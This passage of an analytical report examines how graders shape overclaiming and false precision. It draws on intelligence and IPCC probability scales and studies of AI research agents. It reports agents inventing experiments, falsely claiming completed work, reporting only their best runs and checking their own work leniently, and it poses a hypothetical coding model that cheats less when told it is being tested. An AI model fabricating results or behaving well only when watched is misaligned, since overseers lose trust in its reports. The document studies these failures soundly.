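where the sum runs over the claims. The weight w is 1 for a claim in its original form, 0.6 for a coarser version and 0 for a dropped claim. The value of y is 1 if the evidence supports the claim as it now stands and 0 if not, and e is 1 for every claim that remains. In short, a supported original earns 1 point, a supported coarse claim earns 0.6, a dropped claim earns nothing, and an unsupported claim of either kind loses 1.

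Let p be the probability that the evidence supports the original and q the probability that it supports the coarser version. The original earns 2p − 1 on average and the coarser version earns 1.6q − 1, so the original is the better choice when p is above 0.8q. If the evidence is certain to support the coarser version, the original is the better choice only when its chance of being supported is above 80%.

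The main test used LongFact, a set of 2,280 prompts that call for long factual answers. GPT-5.4 wrote the drafts, which contained 11,705 claims. Huang and colleagues compared their method with several alternatives. "Specificity retained" is the average of the weights w. The last row shows what a selector with perfect knowledge of the support would achieve.

| Method | Claims remaining | Share of these supported | Specificity retained | Value (U) |
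|---|---|---|---|---|
| No editing | 11,705 | 92.3% | 1.000 | 0.846 |
| Give or withhold the whole answer | 7,365 | 98.3% | 0.629 | 0.607 |
| Keep or drop each claim | 10,823 | 98.8% | 0.925 | 0.902 |
| Keep, coarsen or drop, fixed thresholds | 10,948 | 99.3% | 0.863 | 0.852 |
| Keep, coarsen or drop, tuned thresholds | 11,085 | 98.7% | 0.938 | 0.913 |
| Perfect selector | 11,056 | 100% | 0.936 | 0.936 |

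Withholding whole answers was by far the worst method. Based on the table, it removed about 770 unsupported claims but also about 3,570 supported ones. Dropping claims one at a time removed about as many unsupported claims but only about 115 supported ones. This supports grading a research report claim by claim. A grader shouldn't mark a whole paper as undecided because of one open question, or accept all its claims because one finding is solid.

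Nearly all of the improvement over the unedited draft came from dropping claims. Coarsening raised the value by only a further 0.011, much less than the method's design might suggest. The figures imply that the tuned version dropped about 620 claims and rewrote only about 260, or 2% of the total. Coarsening might matter more in research, where a claim is more often too strong than baseless, but the LongFact results can't show whether it does.

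The researchers tuned the thresholds on separate prompts, where they could check whether claims were supported. They chose the pair with the highest value that kept unsupported claims within a conservative limit of 10%. Graders of research conclusions seldom have labels showing which claims are supported. The 0.6 was chosen, not measured. The method edits finished drafts, so it doesn't show what a model would learn if the formula became its reward. A model could probably raise the average by padding its answers with safe, trivial claims.

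Under this formula, an ambiguity penalty lowers the confidence a writer needs to choose exact wording. Suppose a grader gives a supported coarse claim 0.2 points instead of 0.6. The coarse claim then scores 1.2q − 1 on average, and the exact version is the better choice whenever p is above 0.6q. If the coarse claim is certain to be supported, the writer would keep the exact one at any chance above 60%, rather than 80%. A writer who is 65% sure of the year of the Geneva agreement would then state it without a hedge.

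## Intelligence and climate reports that must state likelihoods

US intelligence agencies and the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that reviews climate research, both tell their authors to state how likely their conclusions are, so that different readers interpret the same phrase the same way. These rules work much like an ambiguity penalty on human experts, and researchers have studied their effects.

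### One phrase, odds from 20% to 80%

In March 1951, a US intelligence estimate warned that an attack on Yugoslavia that year was a "serious possibility". As Sherman Kent recalls in *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964), a State Department official then asked what odds the phrase meant. Kent, who sat on the board that produced the estimate, had meant about 65 to 35 in favor of an attack. The official and his colleagues had taken it to mean much lower odds. When Kent asked the other board members, their answers ranged from 20% to 80%. They had all agreed to the sentence without noticing that they disagreed about the risk, so the estimate was equivocal even though nobody had intended it to be.

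*The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (Friedman, Baker and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of the failed Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba in 1961. The US Joint Chiefs of Staff privately put the chance of success at about 30%, but wrote to President Kennedy that the plan had "a fair chance of success". Kennedy took this as favorable.

Kent's remedy was a chart that tied five phrases to odds, such as "probable" for about 75%, give or take 12 points. An earlier draft had eleven phrases, but Kent cut the number because the evidence couldn't support such fine distinctions. One colleague still called the idea "bogus precision", and the chart never became official. Wark's companion survey, *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions*, found general agreement on "probable" but much disagreement on other phrases, which suggests that Kent was right to want definitions for at least those.

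The chart also covered important things that analysts couldn't put odds on. Kent wanted them to call these "possible", with no adjective. But by convention they could not write that a question was impossible to estimate. Customers would ask what the analysts were paid for, or threaten to get a number from somebody who knew less. Analysts sometimes gave in and produced tables of figures labeled as planning assumptions. Once they printed a warning in red across the tables, in case somebody separated the numbers from the caveats. The analysts knew these figures were falsely precise, but produced them because customers penalized "undecided" as an answer.

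### A scale for likelihood and another for confidence

Congress demanded better analysis after the attacks of September 11, 2001 and the mistaken 2002 estimate of Iraq's weapons. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees U.S. intelligence agencies, responded with Intelligence Community Directive 203. ODNI's *IC Analytic Standards* dates the standards to 2007 and lists revisions in 2015 and 2023.

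ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015) requires analysts who express a likelihood in words to use a fixed scale. It runs from "almost no chance" (1–5%) through "very unlikely" (5–20%), "unlikely" (20–45%), "roughly even chance" (45–55%), "likely" (55–80%) and "very likely" (80–95%) to "almost certain" (95–99%). The directive also tells analysts not to avoid difficult judgments just to reduce the risk of being wrong. It accepts uncertainty, but analysts should explain what causes it, discuss plausible alternatives, and name developments that would change their minds.

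The scale has no term for "we can't tell". An analyst with no idea might choose "roughly even chance", and a reader couldn't distinguish this from a well-supported 50%. The directive addresses this with a separate statement of confidence, which describes how good a basis the analyst has for the judgment. Most people would say with high confidence that a fair coin has a 50% chance of landing heads. An analyst of the shutdown experiments might write that there is a roughly even chance that self-preservation explains the results, then add in a separate sentence that confidence is low because the evidence comes from one task. The directive bars analysts from putting a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence because readers confuse them.

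Stating likelihood and confidence in separate sentences didn't end the confusion. A National Intelligence University paper, based on information up to April 2019, reports that the directive never defined the confidence levels. Agencies set their own criteria, and most reports appeared to default to "moderate". The paper also shows that the two scales can't be fully independent. For example, it makes no sense to say that one country will almost certainly invade another tomorrow and that confidence in this is low, because near-certainty needs good evidence. *Analytic Confidence and Political Decision Making* (Friedman and Zeckhauser, 2017) likewise observes that analysts and decision-makers often struggle to define confidence.

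Analysts can also leave the likelihood out. The 2017 US assessment of Russian interference in the 2016 election printed a likelihood scale, but, as Friedman, Baker and colleagues point out, its key judgments used none of the scale's terms. The CIA and FBI had "high confidence" that Russia's president had wanted to help Donald Trump win, while the National Security Agency (NSA) had "moderate confidence". A reader can't tell whether the NSA thought this was less likely or just trusted the sources less.

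### How reviewers grade the reports

Reviewers take a sample of each agency's reports and grade each standard on a four-point scale, according to the National Intelligence University (2024). *The ODNI Rating Scale* (van Gelder, 2019) describes the scoring guide, which isn't public. Two raters agree on a grade from "poor" to "excellent", and a third checks their work. For the standard on making accurate judgments, the grades are instead "unclear", "conditioned" and "unconditioned", and the guide attaches no numbers to them.

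These labels describe the wording of a judgment, not its accuracy, which raters usually can't know yet. If raters treated "unconditioned" as the top grade, analysts would have a reason to remove conditions from their judgments. It is unclear whether raters treat it that way, since the guide doesn't assign scores to the labels.

In *Better Together* (2019), Marcoci, Burgman and colleagues tested the guide on 64 reports about invented intelligence problems. They scored the labels, giving the most points to "unconditioned". Their fifteen raters had marked university essays before and spent two hours practicing together. On a measure where 1 is perfect agreement, single raters reached 0.37, averages of three raters reached 0.61, and averages of all fifteen reached 0.90. Dropping the standard on charts and pictures raised the three-rater score almost as much as adding three more raters would have.

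The raters' comments are more worrying for an ambiguity penalty. Raters felt the guide rewarded "just putting headings and separating information", even when the writer had done it badly. One complained that a probability with no explanation earned a "fair", while a probability with a mistaken explanation lost marks. Under such a rule, a writer is safer giving a bare number than explaining where it came from. The official process may be better, because these raters weren't intelligence officers and worked alone, whereas official raters discuss their grades. But AI developers also use rubrics that mostly reward including things, and often have a single LLM judge apply them.

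### Does rounding a probability lose information?

A colleague of Kent's raised the oldest objection to numerical probabilities, that they are more exact than anybody's knowledge of world politics. Rounding the forecasts tests this, since it shouldn't make them less accurate if the extra digits are noise.

Friedman, Baker and colleagues ran this test on 888,328 forecasts from the Good Judgment Project, a team in a US government forecasting tournament. Between 2011 and 2015, its 1,832 forecasters gave percentages for 380 questions, such as whether North Korea would test a nuclear bomb by a certain date. The researchers rounded each forecast to the middle of the step it fell in, then measured how much this worsened the average Brier score (a measure of error, so lower is better). "Superforecasters" are the top 2% of performers in each year.

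| Scale used for rounding | All forecasters, mean increase in error | Superforecasters, mean | Superforecasters, median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two steps (above or below 50%) | 31.4% | 562.0% | 141.7% |
| Three steps (like confidence levels) | 11.8% | 236.1% | 54.7% |
| Seven equal steps | 1.9% | 40.4% | 10.2% |
| Seven steps of Directive 203 | 0.7% | 6.1% | 1.7% |

Rounding lost information on every scale, so the forecasters' exact numbers weren't just noise. But the loss under Directive 203 was small: the average error of 0.153 rose by 0.7%, or about 0.001. The directive's scale probably did better than seven equal steps because its end steps are narrow and forecasters often used probabilities near 0 and 100%.

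Dividing a probability scale into finer steps soon makes little difference to the Brier score. Misstating a probability raises the expected score by the square of the error, so if a well-calibrated forecaster's beliefs are spread evenly across a step of width w, rounding them to the middle adds w²/12 on average. This is 0.0052 for "likely", which is 25 percentage points wide, 0.0008 for a ten-point step, and less than 0.00001 for a one-point step.

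Friedman, Baker and colleagues divided the probability scale into equal steps and looked for the smallest number at which rounding forecasts did no detectable harm to accuracy. The average superforecaster needed about eleven steps, each roughly nine percentage points wide. This probably understates how precise they could be, because small losses in accuracy are hard to detect. Still, these results don't support the half point in "37.5%", and most forecasters didn't attempt such precision. About three-quarters of their forecasts were multiples of five.

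For ordinary forecasters, rounding extreme forecasts even improved accuracy a little. When the researchers moved forecasts below 14% or above 86% to the middle of those ranges, the error on the median question fell by 0.5%. Some of those forecasters had been too sure, and rounding removed part of the overclaim.

The forecasts all concerned future events and were made on average 76 days before the question closed. The organizers had written each question so that a judge could later settle it. "Does self-preservation explain the shutdown results?" is a different kind of question. Everybody in the tournament also gave numbers, so the study shows what happens when somebody else rounds them, but can't show what the same people would have said if they had been required to use words.

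### What numbers do to readers and writers

Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser (2017), in *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision*, randomly assigned people to probabilities expressed in words or in numbers. The participants were 407 national security officials, mostly military officers, and 3,017 members of the public recruited online.

The first experiment tested the fear that numbers make weak evidence look solid and so encourage rash decisions. Participants read about proposed operations, such as a hostage rescue, with the odds given in words or percentages. The percentages did not raise support for acting. In one sample of officials, they lowered it from 5.33 to 4.52 on a seven-point scale and raised support for waiting for more information from 3.14 to 4.11. They did not significantly change overall support for acting in the other sample of officials, but they lowered the public's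 by 0.45 points.

This is good evidence against the simplest version of the fear, but it has two problems. Both versions of the hostage story included a warning that the estimates were subjective and based on incomplete information, and a number without that warning might mislead more. Readers also may not have taken the words and numbers to mean the same thing. The chance of killing civilians was "unlikely" in the verbal version and 35% in the numerical one, but an earlier review of how people read such terms, which the researchers used elsewhere in the paper, puts "unlikely" at 16%. The same review puts "likely" and "very likely" four or five percentage points above the figures in the story. So the plan may have looked worse in the numerical version. Participants did see a printed scale of the terms, which could have reduced the difference.

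In the second experiment, the participants themselves estimated the probability of 35 statements about foreign affairs, such as whether Russia's economy grew in 2014, using either percentages or a set of seven phrases. Officials who used percentages had average errors 14% higher than those who used phrases, and for the public the gap was 11%. Other ways of turning the phrases into numbers gave smaller gaps, of 6% to 11% for officials. Errors were higher with percentages mainly because people gave more extreme estimates. Officials' estimates averaged 26 percentage points away from 50% with numbers and 19 with phrases.

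These officials' problem was overclaiming, not needless decimals, so the charge of false precision seems misplaced. The percentage scale made overclaiming easier by letting them write 0 or 100%. The gap was concentrated among the weakest participants. Without the worst quarter, it fell to 5% for officials, and in the better half it wasn't statistically significant.

Practice probably explains much of the difference between the two studies. Tournament forecasters answered many questions and received scores, while the officials filled in one survey. In *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think*, Friedman (2025) tested 1,894 national security officials and found that two minutes of training significantly reduced their overconfidence. National security bureaucracies require a format that would let somebody check their analysts' calibration. Yet most of them don't systematically collect the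 data needed to find biases such as overconfidence, according to Friedman.

Requiring reports to state likelihoods doesn't always lead to overclaiming. Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser cite Mandel and Barnes's study of Canadian intelligence estimates, which found that the analysts were underconfident overall.

### High confidence in vague claims

The IPCC's experience shows how a required format can encourage the vagueness it was meant to prevent. For its Fourth Assessment Report, published in 2007, the IPCC gave its authors three scales. The first expressed likelihood, with "likely" meaning a probability of more than 66%. The second expressed confidence as the chance that a statement was correct, with "high confidence" meaning about 8 in 10. The third described the amount of evidence and the level of agreement in words.

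In 2010, after critics found errors in the IPCC's report, the United Nations and the IPCC asked the InterAcademy Council, an organization of national science academies, to review the IPCC's procedures. The council's review, *Climate Change Assessments* (2010), found that authors had misused the confidence scale in the volume on climate impacts. They had attached "high confidence" to some statements with little evidence behind them and to some so vague that they would be hard to refute.

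The review's example of thin evidence was a prediction that yields from rain-fed farming in some African countries "could be reduced by up to 50%" by 2020. The prediction is also hard to refute, even though it gives a number that readers will remember. A fall of 5% would be consistent with "up to 50%", and "could" allows for no fall at all.

The second fault comes from requiring authors to state their confidence. If high confidence looks better than low, they can raise theirs by weakening the claim. For example, an author can be 99% sure that climate change will affect farming in some regions, because few people would dispute it.

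The Council recommended that authors use numerical probabilities only for well-defined outcomes with enough evidence. The IPCC revised its rules the same year. Its *Guidance Note for Lead Authors* (Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues, 2010) changed confidence from a probability to a verbal judgment between "very low" and "very high", based on the evidence and how far experts agree. Authors normally add a likelihood only when confidence is high or very high, and they should leave a traceable account of how they reached each judgment.

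The likelihood scale itself survived, and it differs from the American one.

| Term | Directive 203 | IPCC |
|---|---|---|
| Very likely | 80–95% | 90–100% |
| Likely | 55–80% | 66–100% |
| Unlikely | 20–45% | 0–33% |
| Very unlikely | 5–20% | 0–10% |

A 60% chance is "likely" in an American intelligence report but not in an IPCC climate report. The IPCC's ranges also overlap, so a cautious author can call a "very likely" result "likely" and still be right. An American intelligence analyst who is 90% sure, however, is not supposed to write "likely".

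Later studies suggest that defining these terms isn't enough to make people read them as intended. *The Interpretation of IPCC Probabilistic Statements Around the World* (Budescu, Por and colleagues, 2014) tested readers in 24 countries. Readers generally took the terms to mean something closer to 50% than the IPCC intended, but they interpreted them more accurately when the numerical range appeared next to the term. Adding the range takes little effort, and any grader could require it.

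In *Statistical Language Backs Conservatism in Climate-Change Assessments*, Herrando-Pérez, Bradshaw and colleagues (2019) studied the language of the Fifth Assessment Report, the first under the new rules. They found that its average confidence was only "medium", and argue that the IPCC's tone is too cautious. They may be right, but the average can't show this, because medium confidence is correct if the evidence is middling. Testing their view requires comparing the report's claims with the evidence or with what later happened.

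The two institutions differ most on what an author should do when the evidence is thin. Directive 203 pushes the analyst to give a likelihood anyway and to explain the weak basis separately. The IPCC usually has the author withhold the likelihood. The American rule produces more statements that can be scored later, but it also produces odds based on little evidence. The IPCC's rule lets authors honestly say they are undecided, but it also lets them avoid a commitment by calling the evidence limited. Which rule is better for a research grader depends on whether anyone will later score the odds.

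Neither format controls what the author claims, and neither do rewards for stated probabilities. The tournament avoided this problem by having someone else write the questions.

### Incredible certitude

The economist Charles Manski argues that policy analysts face the same pressure as Kent's colleagues did. His *Policy Analysis with Incredible Certitude* (2011) describes how analysts make exact predictions from assumptions too strong to be credible. Scientists reward striking findings, and the public and its leaders reward simple analyses with a clear recommendation. An analyst can always reach a more certain conclusion by making stronger assumptions.

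One of Manski's main examples is the Congressional Budget Office, which tells the US Congress what proposed laws would cost. In March 2010 it estimated that the health care bills then before Congress would reduce federal deficits by $138 billion over ten years. It gave no range, even though the result depended on how millions of people, employers and insurers would respond to the law. The saving was also a fairly small difference between large amounts. Expanding insurance would cost about $940 billion gross, so if that cost alone turned out 15% higher, the whole saving would disappear.

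For the following decade, the same office gave only a broad range because it considered the uncertainty too great for yearly figures. Careful people produced both estimates using similar methods, but the budget process required a single number only for the first ten years. The estimates for the years before 2020 were probably uncertain too.

The usual reply is that decision-makers need a single figure. Congress has rules that compare a bill's cost with a limit, and a range might fall on both sides of that limit. Each party could quote whichever end it liked, so the range would be as equivocal as vague wording. An office that always gives one number, by a method fixed in advance, at least treats every bill alike. I think this is a reasonable defense of having an official figure, but it doesn't justify publishing the figure alone.

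Manski proposes publishing a range as well, as the Bank of England does with charts that show a widening range of possible outcomes around its forecasts. Congress could still use one point in the range for its rules, and members could see whether a bill stays within the limit comfortably or by luck.

The same arrangement would work for a research conclusion. Somebody deciding whether to deploy a model may need a single probability, such as "about 40%", to compare with a threshold. They also need to know whether better evidence could easily move it to 10% or 80%, so they can decide whether to run another experiment first.

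## Overclaiming in research written by AI systems

AI systems now run experiments and write full papers about the results, and several groups have compared those papers with the work behind them. Many of the papers claim more than their results support. Graders may be part of the reason, but a system can also overclaim because it reasons badly, copies habits from its training text, or reports only its best runs.

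### Two papers reviewed by people who had studied the same questions

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, ran what they call shadow evaluations. They gave an AI agent (a model that uses tools and works through many steps by itself) the main research question from each of two unpublished papers, then asked researchers who had written those papers to review what the agent wrote. The reviewers had spent months on the same question, and the agents couldn't find the answer online.

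One question was whether a language model's personality traits can be measured and controlled by changing its weights. The other was how to detect when models like TabPFN, which make predictions from tables of data, become less accurate because new data differ from the old. Both agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 for calls to the model, and a separate budget for computing hardware. They could also send drafts to AI reviewers.

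| | Personality traits | TabPFN |
|---|---|---|
| Quality (out of 4) | 2 | 1 |
| Clarity (out of 4) | 1 | 2 |
| Significance (out of 4) | 2 | 2 |
| Originality (out of 4) | 3 | 2 |
| Overall (out of 6) | 2, "reject" | 1, "strong reject" |

According to Kirgis and colleagues, the comments on quality criticized unprincipled choices of data and experiments, and conclusions that "did not follow from the evidence". The clearest example is in the TabPFN paper, where the agent tested a few of the model's internal signals, found that they didn't work well enough, and concluded that no internal signal would help. The human reviewer called this "proof by example".

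The agent's own AI reviewer counted six signals. If 39% of all possible signals worked and these six were a random sample, all six would still fail about 5% of the time (0.61⁶ ≈ 0.05), so six failures barely rule out a success rate as high as 39%. The sample probably wasn't random either, because the agent designed the signals itself.

Both papers were nevertheless full of caveats. The reviewer of the personality paper called its prose "dense and heavily hedged", and the TabPFN reviewer praised the agent for stating its limitations but thought it sometimes overstated them. Hedging in one part of a paper evidently doesn't prevent an overclaim in another. A grader that penalized papers for the number of hedges would have pushed the agent to delete the caveats, but wouldn't have penalized the sweeping claim in the introduction.

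The agents' AI reviewer never recommended acceptance in about fifteen rounds of revision. It identified the TabPFN overclaim, noting that failure on six hand-designed statistics does not show that internal signals have no advantage. But it listed the most serious problems among many minor ones, and the agents gave them all similar weight. They mostly added caveats and narrowed their claims when they needed a better experiment or a new approach.

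Criticism therefore made these agents hedge more, whereas an ambiguity penalty would be expected to make them hedge less. The task still pushed them towards a conclusion by requiring them to submit a paper. Kirgis and colleagues suggest that this requirement may have led the TabPFN agent to write up a negative result.

The researchers also searched the logs for hidden or misrepresented results and found none in the final papers. Helper agents had hallucinated or misrepresented results five times, and the main agent caught every case. The TabPFN overclaim was a bad inference from real experiments.

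Two papers are too few to establish a rate. The reviewers knew that an AI system had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approach to the question. Some of the researchers disclose that they are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself rapidly. The researchers repeated the TabPFN task with GPT-5.6 Sol and saw many of the same failures, including experiments too small to support much. However, that agent reported a negative finding rather than inventing a positive one.

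### Invented work is more common than overstated conclusions

*Into the Unknown* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger test. Ten scientists, nearly all with ties to US national laboratories, proposed 15 follow-ups to their own papers and set the conditions for a good follow-up. Nine agents attempted each one, producing 135 papers. GPT-6 Astra, acting as judge, compared every paper with its code and logs. No paper met all the conditions, and 114 failed the integrity check.

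Most of these 114 failures concerned the record of what the agent had done rather than overstated conclusions. The table separates the three agents that passed the check at least once (GPT-6 Astra, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5) from the six that never did. It leaves out some rarer problems, and one paper can have several problems.

| Problem | Three best agents (45 papers) | Other six agents (90 papers) |
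|---|---|---|
| Paper and code don't match | 10 | 80 |
| Reported numbers contradict the evidence | 8 | 77 |
| False claims of completed work | 7 | 61 |
| Misleading comparisons or conclusions | 0 | 21 |
| Any integrity problem | 24 | 90 |

False claims of completed work appeared in 68 papers and misleading comparisons or conclusions in 21. An agent that reports five runs after doing three has made a false statement about its own actions, which a grader with the logs can check. But if the agent does all five runs and then overclaims by saying its method works in general, the grader can't detect that from the logs alone.

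The zero for the best agents is encouraging, but it probably understates how often they overclaim. The judge answered specific questions about each project, so it could miss overclaims that those questions didn't cover. Under a separate rubric, it found the analysis or explanation inadequate in 104 of the 135 papers. The judge was GPT-6 Astra, and some of the papers were its own.

The total of 114 also depends on the judge. In *Beyond fabrication*, Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026) had a second model grade 30 of the papers, and it passed twice as many as the first judge had. They also traced 256 numerical claims from 18 papers by hand. About four in five of the unsupported numbers were in the agent's files but came from a different experiment, metric or run. These misattributed numbers look as exact as correct ones, and a simple check that a number appears somewhere in the files accepted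 87% to 95% of them.

Rerunning the code doesn't catch every overclaim. *Beyond the Text* (2026) audited 96 code repositories that research agents had produced. The reported results could be reproduced in 33 of them, but eight of those still had claims that didn't match the code.

*Into the Unknown* also shows what could go wrong if a developer rewarded clear results in training. A paper had to reach the scientist's targets to pass, and 83 papers missed them. In one case, GPT-5.6 Sol found that its method had missed its efficiency target and did worse on three new materials, and it wrote the paper around those results. Lee and colleagues count this as a failure to improve the method, which is fair criticism of the research, but the agent reported the outcome honestly. A paper that falsely reported success would pass unless the integrity check caught the lie, so a developer who used the targets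 as a reward without that check would train the model to lie.

### Conclusions about medical evidence

An agent can also overclaim when it summarizes other people's studies. *Can AI Agents Synthesize Scientific Conclusions in Health?* (Jung, Diniz and colleagues, 2026) introduces SciConBench, a benchmark built from Cochrane reviews, which combine the available studies on a medical question and describe how certain the evidence is. Agents had to answer the same questions (268 in the main test) by searching the web, with the review itself blocked.

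An LLM judge split each answer into single facts and compared them with the review. Precision is the share of the answer's facts that the review supports, multiplied by one minus the share it contradicts. If the review supports five of an answer's ten facts and contradicts one, precision is 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45. Recall is the share of the review's conclusions that the answer covers, and the F1 score combines the two. The best of the eight original systems, OpenAI's o3-deep-research, averaged an F1 of 0.337, and the newer GPT-6.1 Sol reached 0.411. The reviewers' own conclusions, submitted as answers, scored 0.95.

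Leaving out a finding also lowers F1, so these scores don't measure overclaiming alone. Omissions explain much of o3-deep-research's low score, since its recall was only 0.342. The share of conclusions that included at least one fact the review contradicted is more relevant. It ranged from 45% to 84% across systems, but it counts reversed findings as well as exaggerated ones.

The most useful evidence comes from 20 agent logs that Jung and colleagues read closely. In 18, the agent made errors when combining the evidence, while only six showed errors in finding or choosing sources. Some agents overclaimed by overstating the certainty of evidence rated "very uncertain". Others showed false precision by giving effect sizes that appeared in none of the sources they had found. The 18 may include other mistakes, so it is unclear how many involved overclaiming or false precision, but better search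 alone would probably not fix most of them.

### A reviewer who rewards invented experiments

Miyai, Toyooka and colleagues (2025), in *Jr. AI Scientist and Its Risk Report*, give the most direct example of a grader encouraging false claims. Their system starts from a published paper, tries to improve its method, and writes up the result. AI reviewers comment on the draft, and a writing agent revises it.

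A common criticism was that the draft needed more ablation studies, which remove parts of a method to see what each contributes. The writing agent often responded by inventing the studies, and the review score went up. Telling it not to invent results didn't stop this. Giving it detailed, well-organized summaries of the real experiments helped more, but the finished papers still described some secondary experiments that nobody had run.

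The final scores had a similar problem. The system wrote several papers extending the same method, and the researchers picked one that an AI reviewer had scored 6. Two others had scored 6.25 and 6.5 but contained more false numbers and claims. The writing agent also exaggerated what figures showed and gave groundless explanations of why a method had worked.

In the earlier model of verdicts, a false claim raises the expected score when the chance of detection, d, is low. Reviewers who see only the text cannot reliably tell an invented ablation from a real one, so d is close to zero and inventing one helps the score. However, the reviewer asked for more evidence, not a firmer conclusion. This was also not training, because the reviewer's comments changed a draft and not the model's weights.

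Criticism led to invented experiments here but to extra caveats in the shadow evaluations, perhaps because the newer model was more honest. The difference may also have arisen because the agents in the shadow evaluations could run a new experiment when a reviewer asked for one, while the writing agent in Jr. AI Scientist was revising a paper after the experiments had ended. If that is the reason, a grader who demands stronger evidence should make sure the model can obtain it.

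### Agents that corrected their own claims

Agents sometimes withdraw overclaims without being told to. *A Society of AI Scientists*, a preprint from November 2026, describes 936 agents that 35 laboratories ran for twelve weeks. The agents wrote 936 studies, shared their code and data, and reviewed one another's work. Maier (2026) reports in *A Society of 936 AI Scientists* that 20 of the 62 agents in the first laboratory publicly corrected their own claims before publication. They made 32 corrections, often within hours of announcing a result.

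That is good evidence that agents can notice their own mistakes, though it doesn't show how many false claims they left uncorrected. Conditions also favored correction, because most experiments used models small enough for other agents to rerun the code, and a ledger linked 1.92 million reported numbers to the files behind them. Agents that audited headline results reproduced every claim they tested.

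They were much worse at interpreting correct numbers. Of 552 abstracts reporting null results, 68% treated a statistically nonsignificant result as proof of no effect. Suppose a test finds that a new method improves accuracy by 3 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −1 to 7. The result isn't significant, but the data are compatible with an improvement of 7 points. Saying the method has no effect would be an overclaim, and the correct conclusion is that the test was inconclusive.

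The usual reward for positive results was weaker for these abstracts. Negative results earned the same credit, and only 22.6% of all the studies reported support for their main hypothesis. The agents still overclaimed, but in the negative direction, possibly because a firm "no" looked more like a finding than "we can't tell" did. However, people often make the same statistical mistake, so the agents may have made it without any incentive.

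One laboratory's agents founded a journal in the last week, and it flagged overclaiming in about three-quarters of its submissions. Its text-only referees caught the flaw in 11 of 16 broken drafts, but they raised the same objection to 10 of the 16 corrected versions because those versions disclosed the limitation. Disclosing a weakness therefore barely reduced the chance of an objection, and training a model on such reviews would do little to encourage disclosure.

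Other judges rated the agents more favorably. According to a summary of the preprint in Torres (2026), *No. 036*, raters found the agents' claims more measured than those in recent human papers. Maier puts the gap at 2.08 points on a ten-point scale, based on ratings by two Gemini models that compared 202 agent studies with matched human preprints. These judges saw only the text, so they could assess whether a claim sounded measured but not whether the data supported it. The agents' overall advantage also came entirely from the first laboratory, which had a structured process for replicating results.

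### Weighing the possible causes

None of these studies isolates the effect of penalizing ambiguity. They examine finished models instead of training two copies of a model that differ only in whether the grader penalizes undecided conclusions. The closest experiment is still the one on image captions, which isn't about research. The studies do suggest which other causes contribute to overclaiming.

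*Selective reporting* can create an overclaim even when the agent's wording is cautious. Suppose a new method is exactly as good as the old one, and its score varies between runs with a standard deviation of one point. The best of ten runs will be about 1.5 points above the average, so reporting only that run can make the new method look better than the old one. Alfaqeeh and colleagues describe a case study, InnovationEval, in which agents submitted the best of many nearly identical runs and barely disclosed it, if at all. Little of the claimed improvement remained after a correction for the selection. Nihar Shah, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, found that two earlier research systems also reported only their best runs and made up data, according to a news report carried by Library Learning Space. A grader who rewards large improvements would encourage selective reporting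 even without rewarding or penalizing hedging.

*Weak reasoning* explains many of the errors in SciConBench and the leap from six failed signals to "no signal works". It can also lead an agent to claim falsely that its work is complete. In one run from *Into the Unknown*, Claude Fable 5 left four planned experiments off its schedule, then used the same schedule to check whether it had finished. The check showed 41 of 41 runs complete. Lee and colleagues found such lenient self-checking in 58 of the 64 runs they inspected. *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* describes older agents that similarly declared success despite obvious failures.

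The AI reviewer in the TabPFN run stated exactly why the conclusion didn't follow, but the system left the overclaim in the paper anyway, so weak reasoning isn't the whole explanation. The writing agent may have been bad at ranking criticisms, or it may have learned that a paper needs a strong claim. It is hard to tell from the logs which explanation is right.

Training text could teach that second habit, since published papers tend to favor positive findings over null results. Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science* that current AI is poor at negation in science, though that alone wouldn't show that training text is the reason. A learned bias towards positive findings would help explain why some agents exaggerate their successes. It fits less well with the shadow evaluations, where both agents gave up their positive claims,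 or with the 936-agent study, where most results were negative. Training text could still have taught those agents to mistake a non-significant result for no effect.

*Graders' preferences* are a plausible cause of overclaiming because reward models and LLM judges often mark down hedged answers, as earlier sections described. The invented ablations show that a reviewer can reward a false claim, and the agents' journal shows that reviewers may object to honest disclosure. Neither example shows how much of the overclaiming in finished models came from training on such scores. The heavily hedged papers in the shadow evaluations suggest that whatever graders trained Claude Opus 4.8 did not teach it to avoid caveats in long documents.

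The results for newer models complicate the comparison further. In *Into the Unknown*, the three best agents falsely claimed to have completed work much less often than the others did. Better reasoning could explain the difference, or developers may have begun to penalize false reports more heavily. If heavier penalties explain it, graders can reduce this kind of false claim as well as encourage it, at least when they can check the logs.

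## Grading an undecided conclusion when raters disagree

A model that behaves well in a test may behave differently in use. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), an absence of observed failures doesn't establish that a model is reliable, and readers should weigh that absence alongside findings on evaluation awareness (a model's recognition that it is being tested). Researchers can disagree sharply about what this awareness means, so it is a good trial case for graders.

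Suppose a coding model takes forbidden shortcuts in 20% of its runs, but in only 5% when the prompt adds "This is a safety test". Some researchers think the model has aims that it hides from testers, and they note that its written reasoning sometimes mentions who will check the files. Others think the model interprets "safety test" as a request to be careful and complies. The drop is smaller when the notice uses only the word "test", which fits this second view.

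A new notice could help separate the two readings: "Please follow the rules carefully. Nobody will check the files." If the model obeys cues, shortcuts should stay rare. If it behaves only when watched, they should return, say in more than 10% of runs. Neither prediction is certain, because a scheming model might not believe the notice and an obedient one might take it as permission. Suppose both schools agree that shortcuts are 80% likely to return if the model has hidden aims and 20% likely if it is obedient.

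A careful writer who puts the probability of hidden aims at 40% should then expect shortcuts to return with probability 0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.44. The probability of hidden aims rises to 73% (0.32/0.44) if shortcuts return and falls to 14% (0.08/0.56) if they don't. Here are four conclusions that an AI research assistant might write before anyone runs the experiment.

- *Equivocal:* "The model's conduct under observation raises serious questions about its aims, and confirms how strongly prompts shape behaviour."
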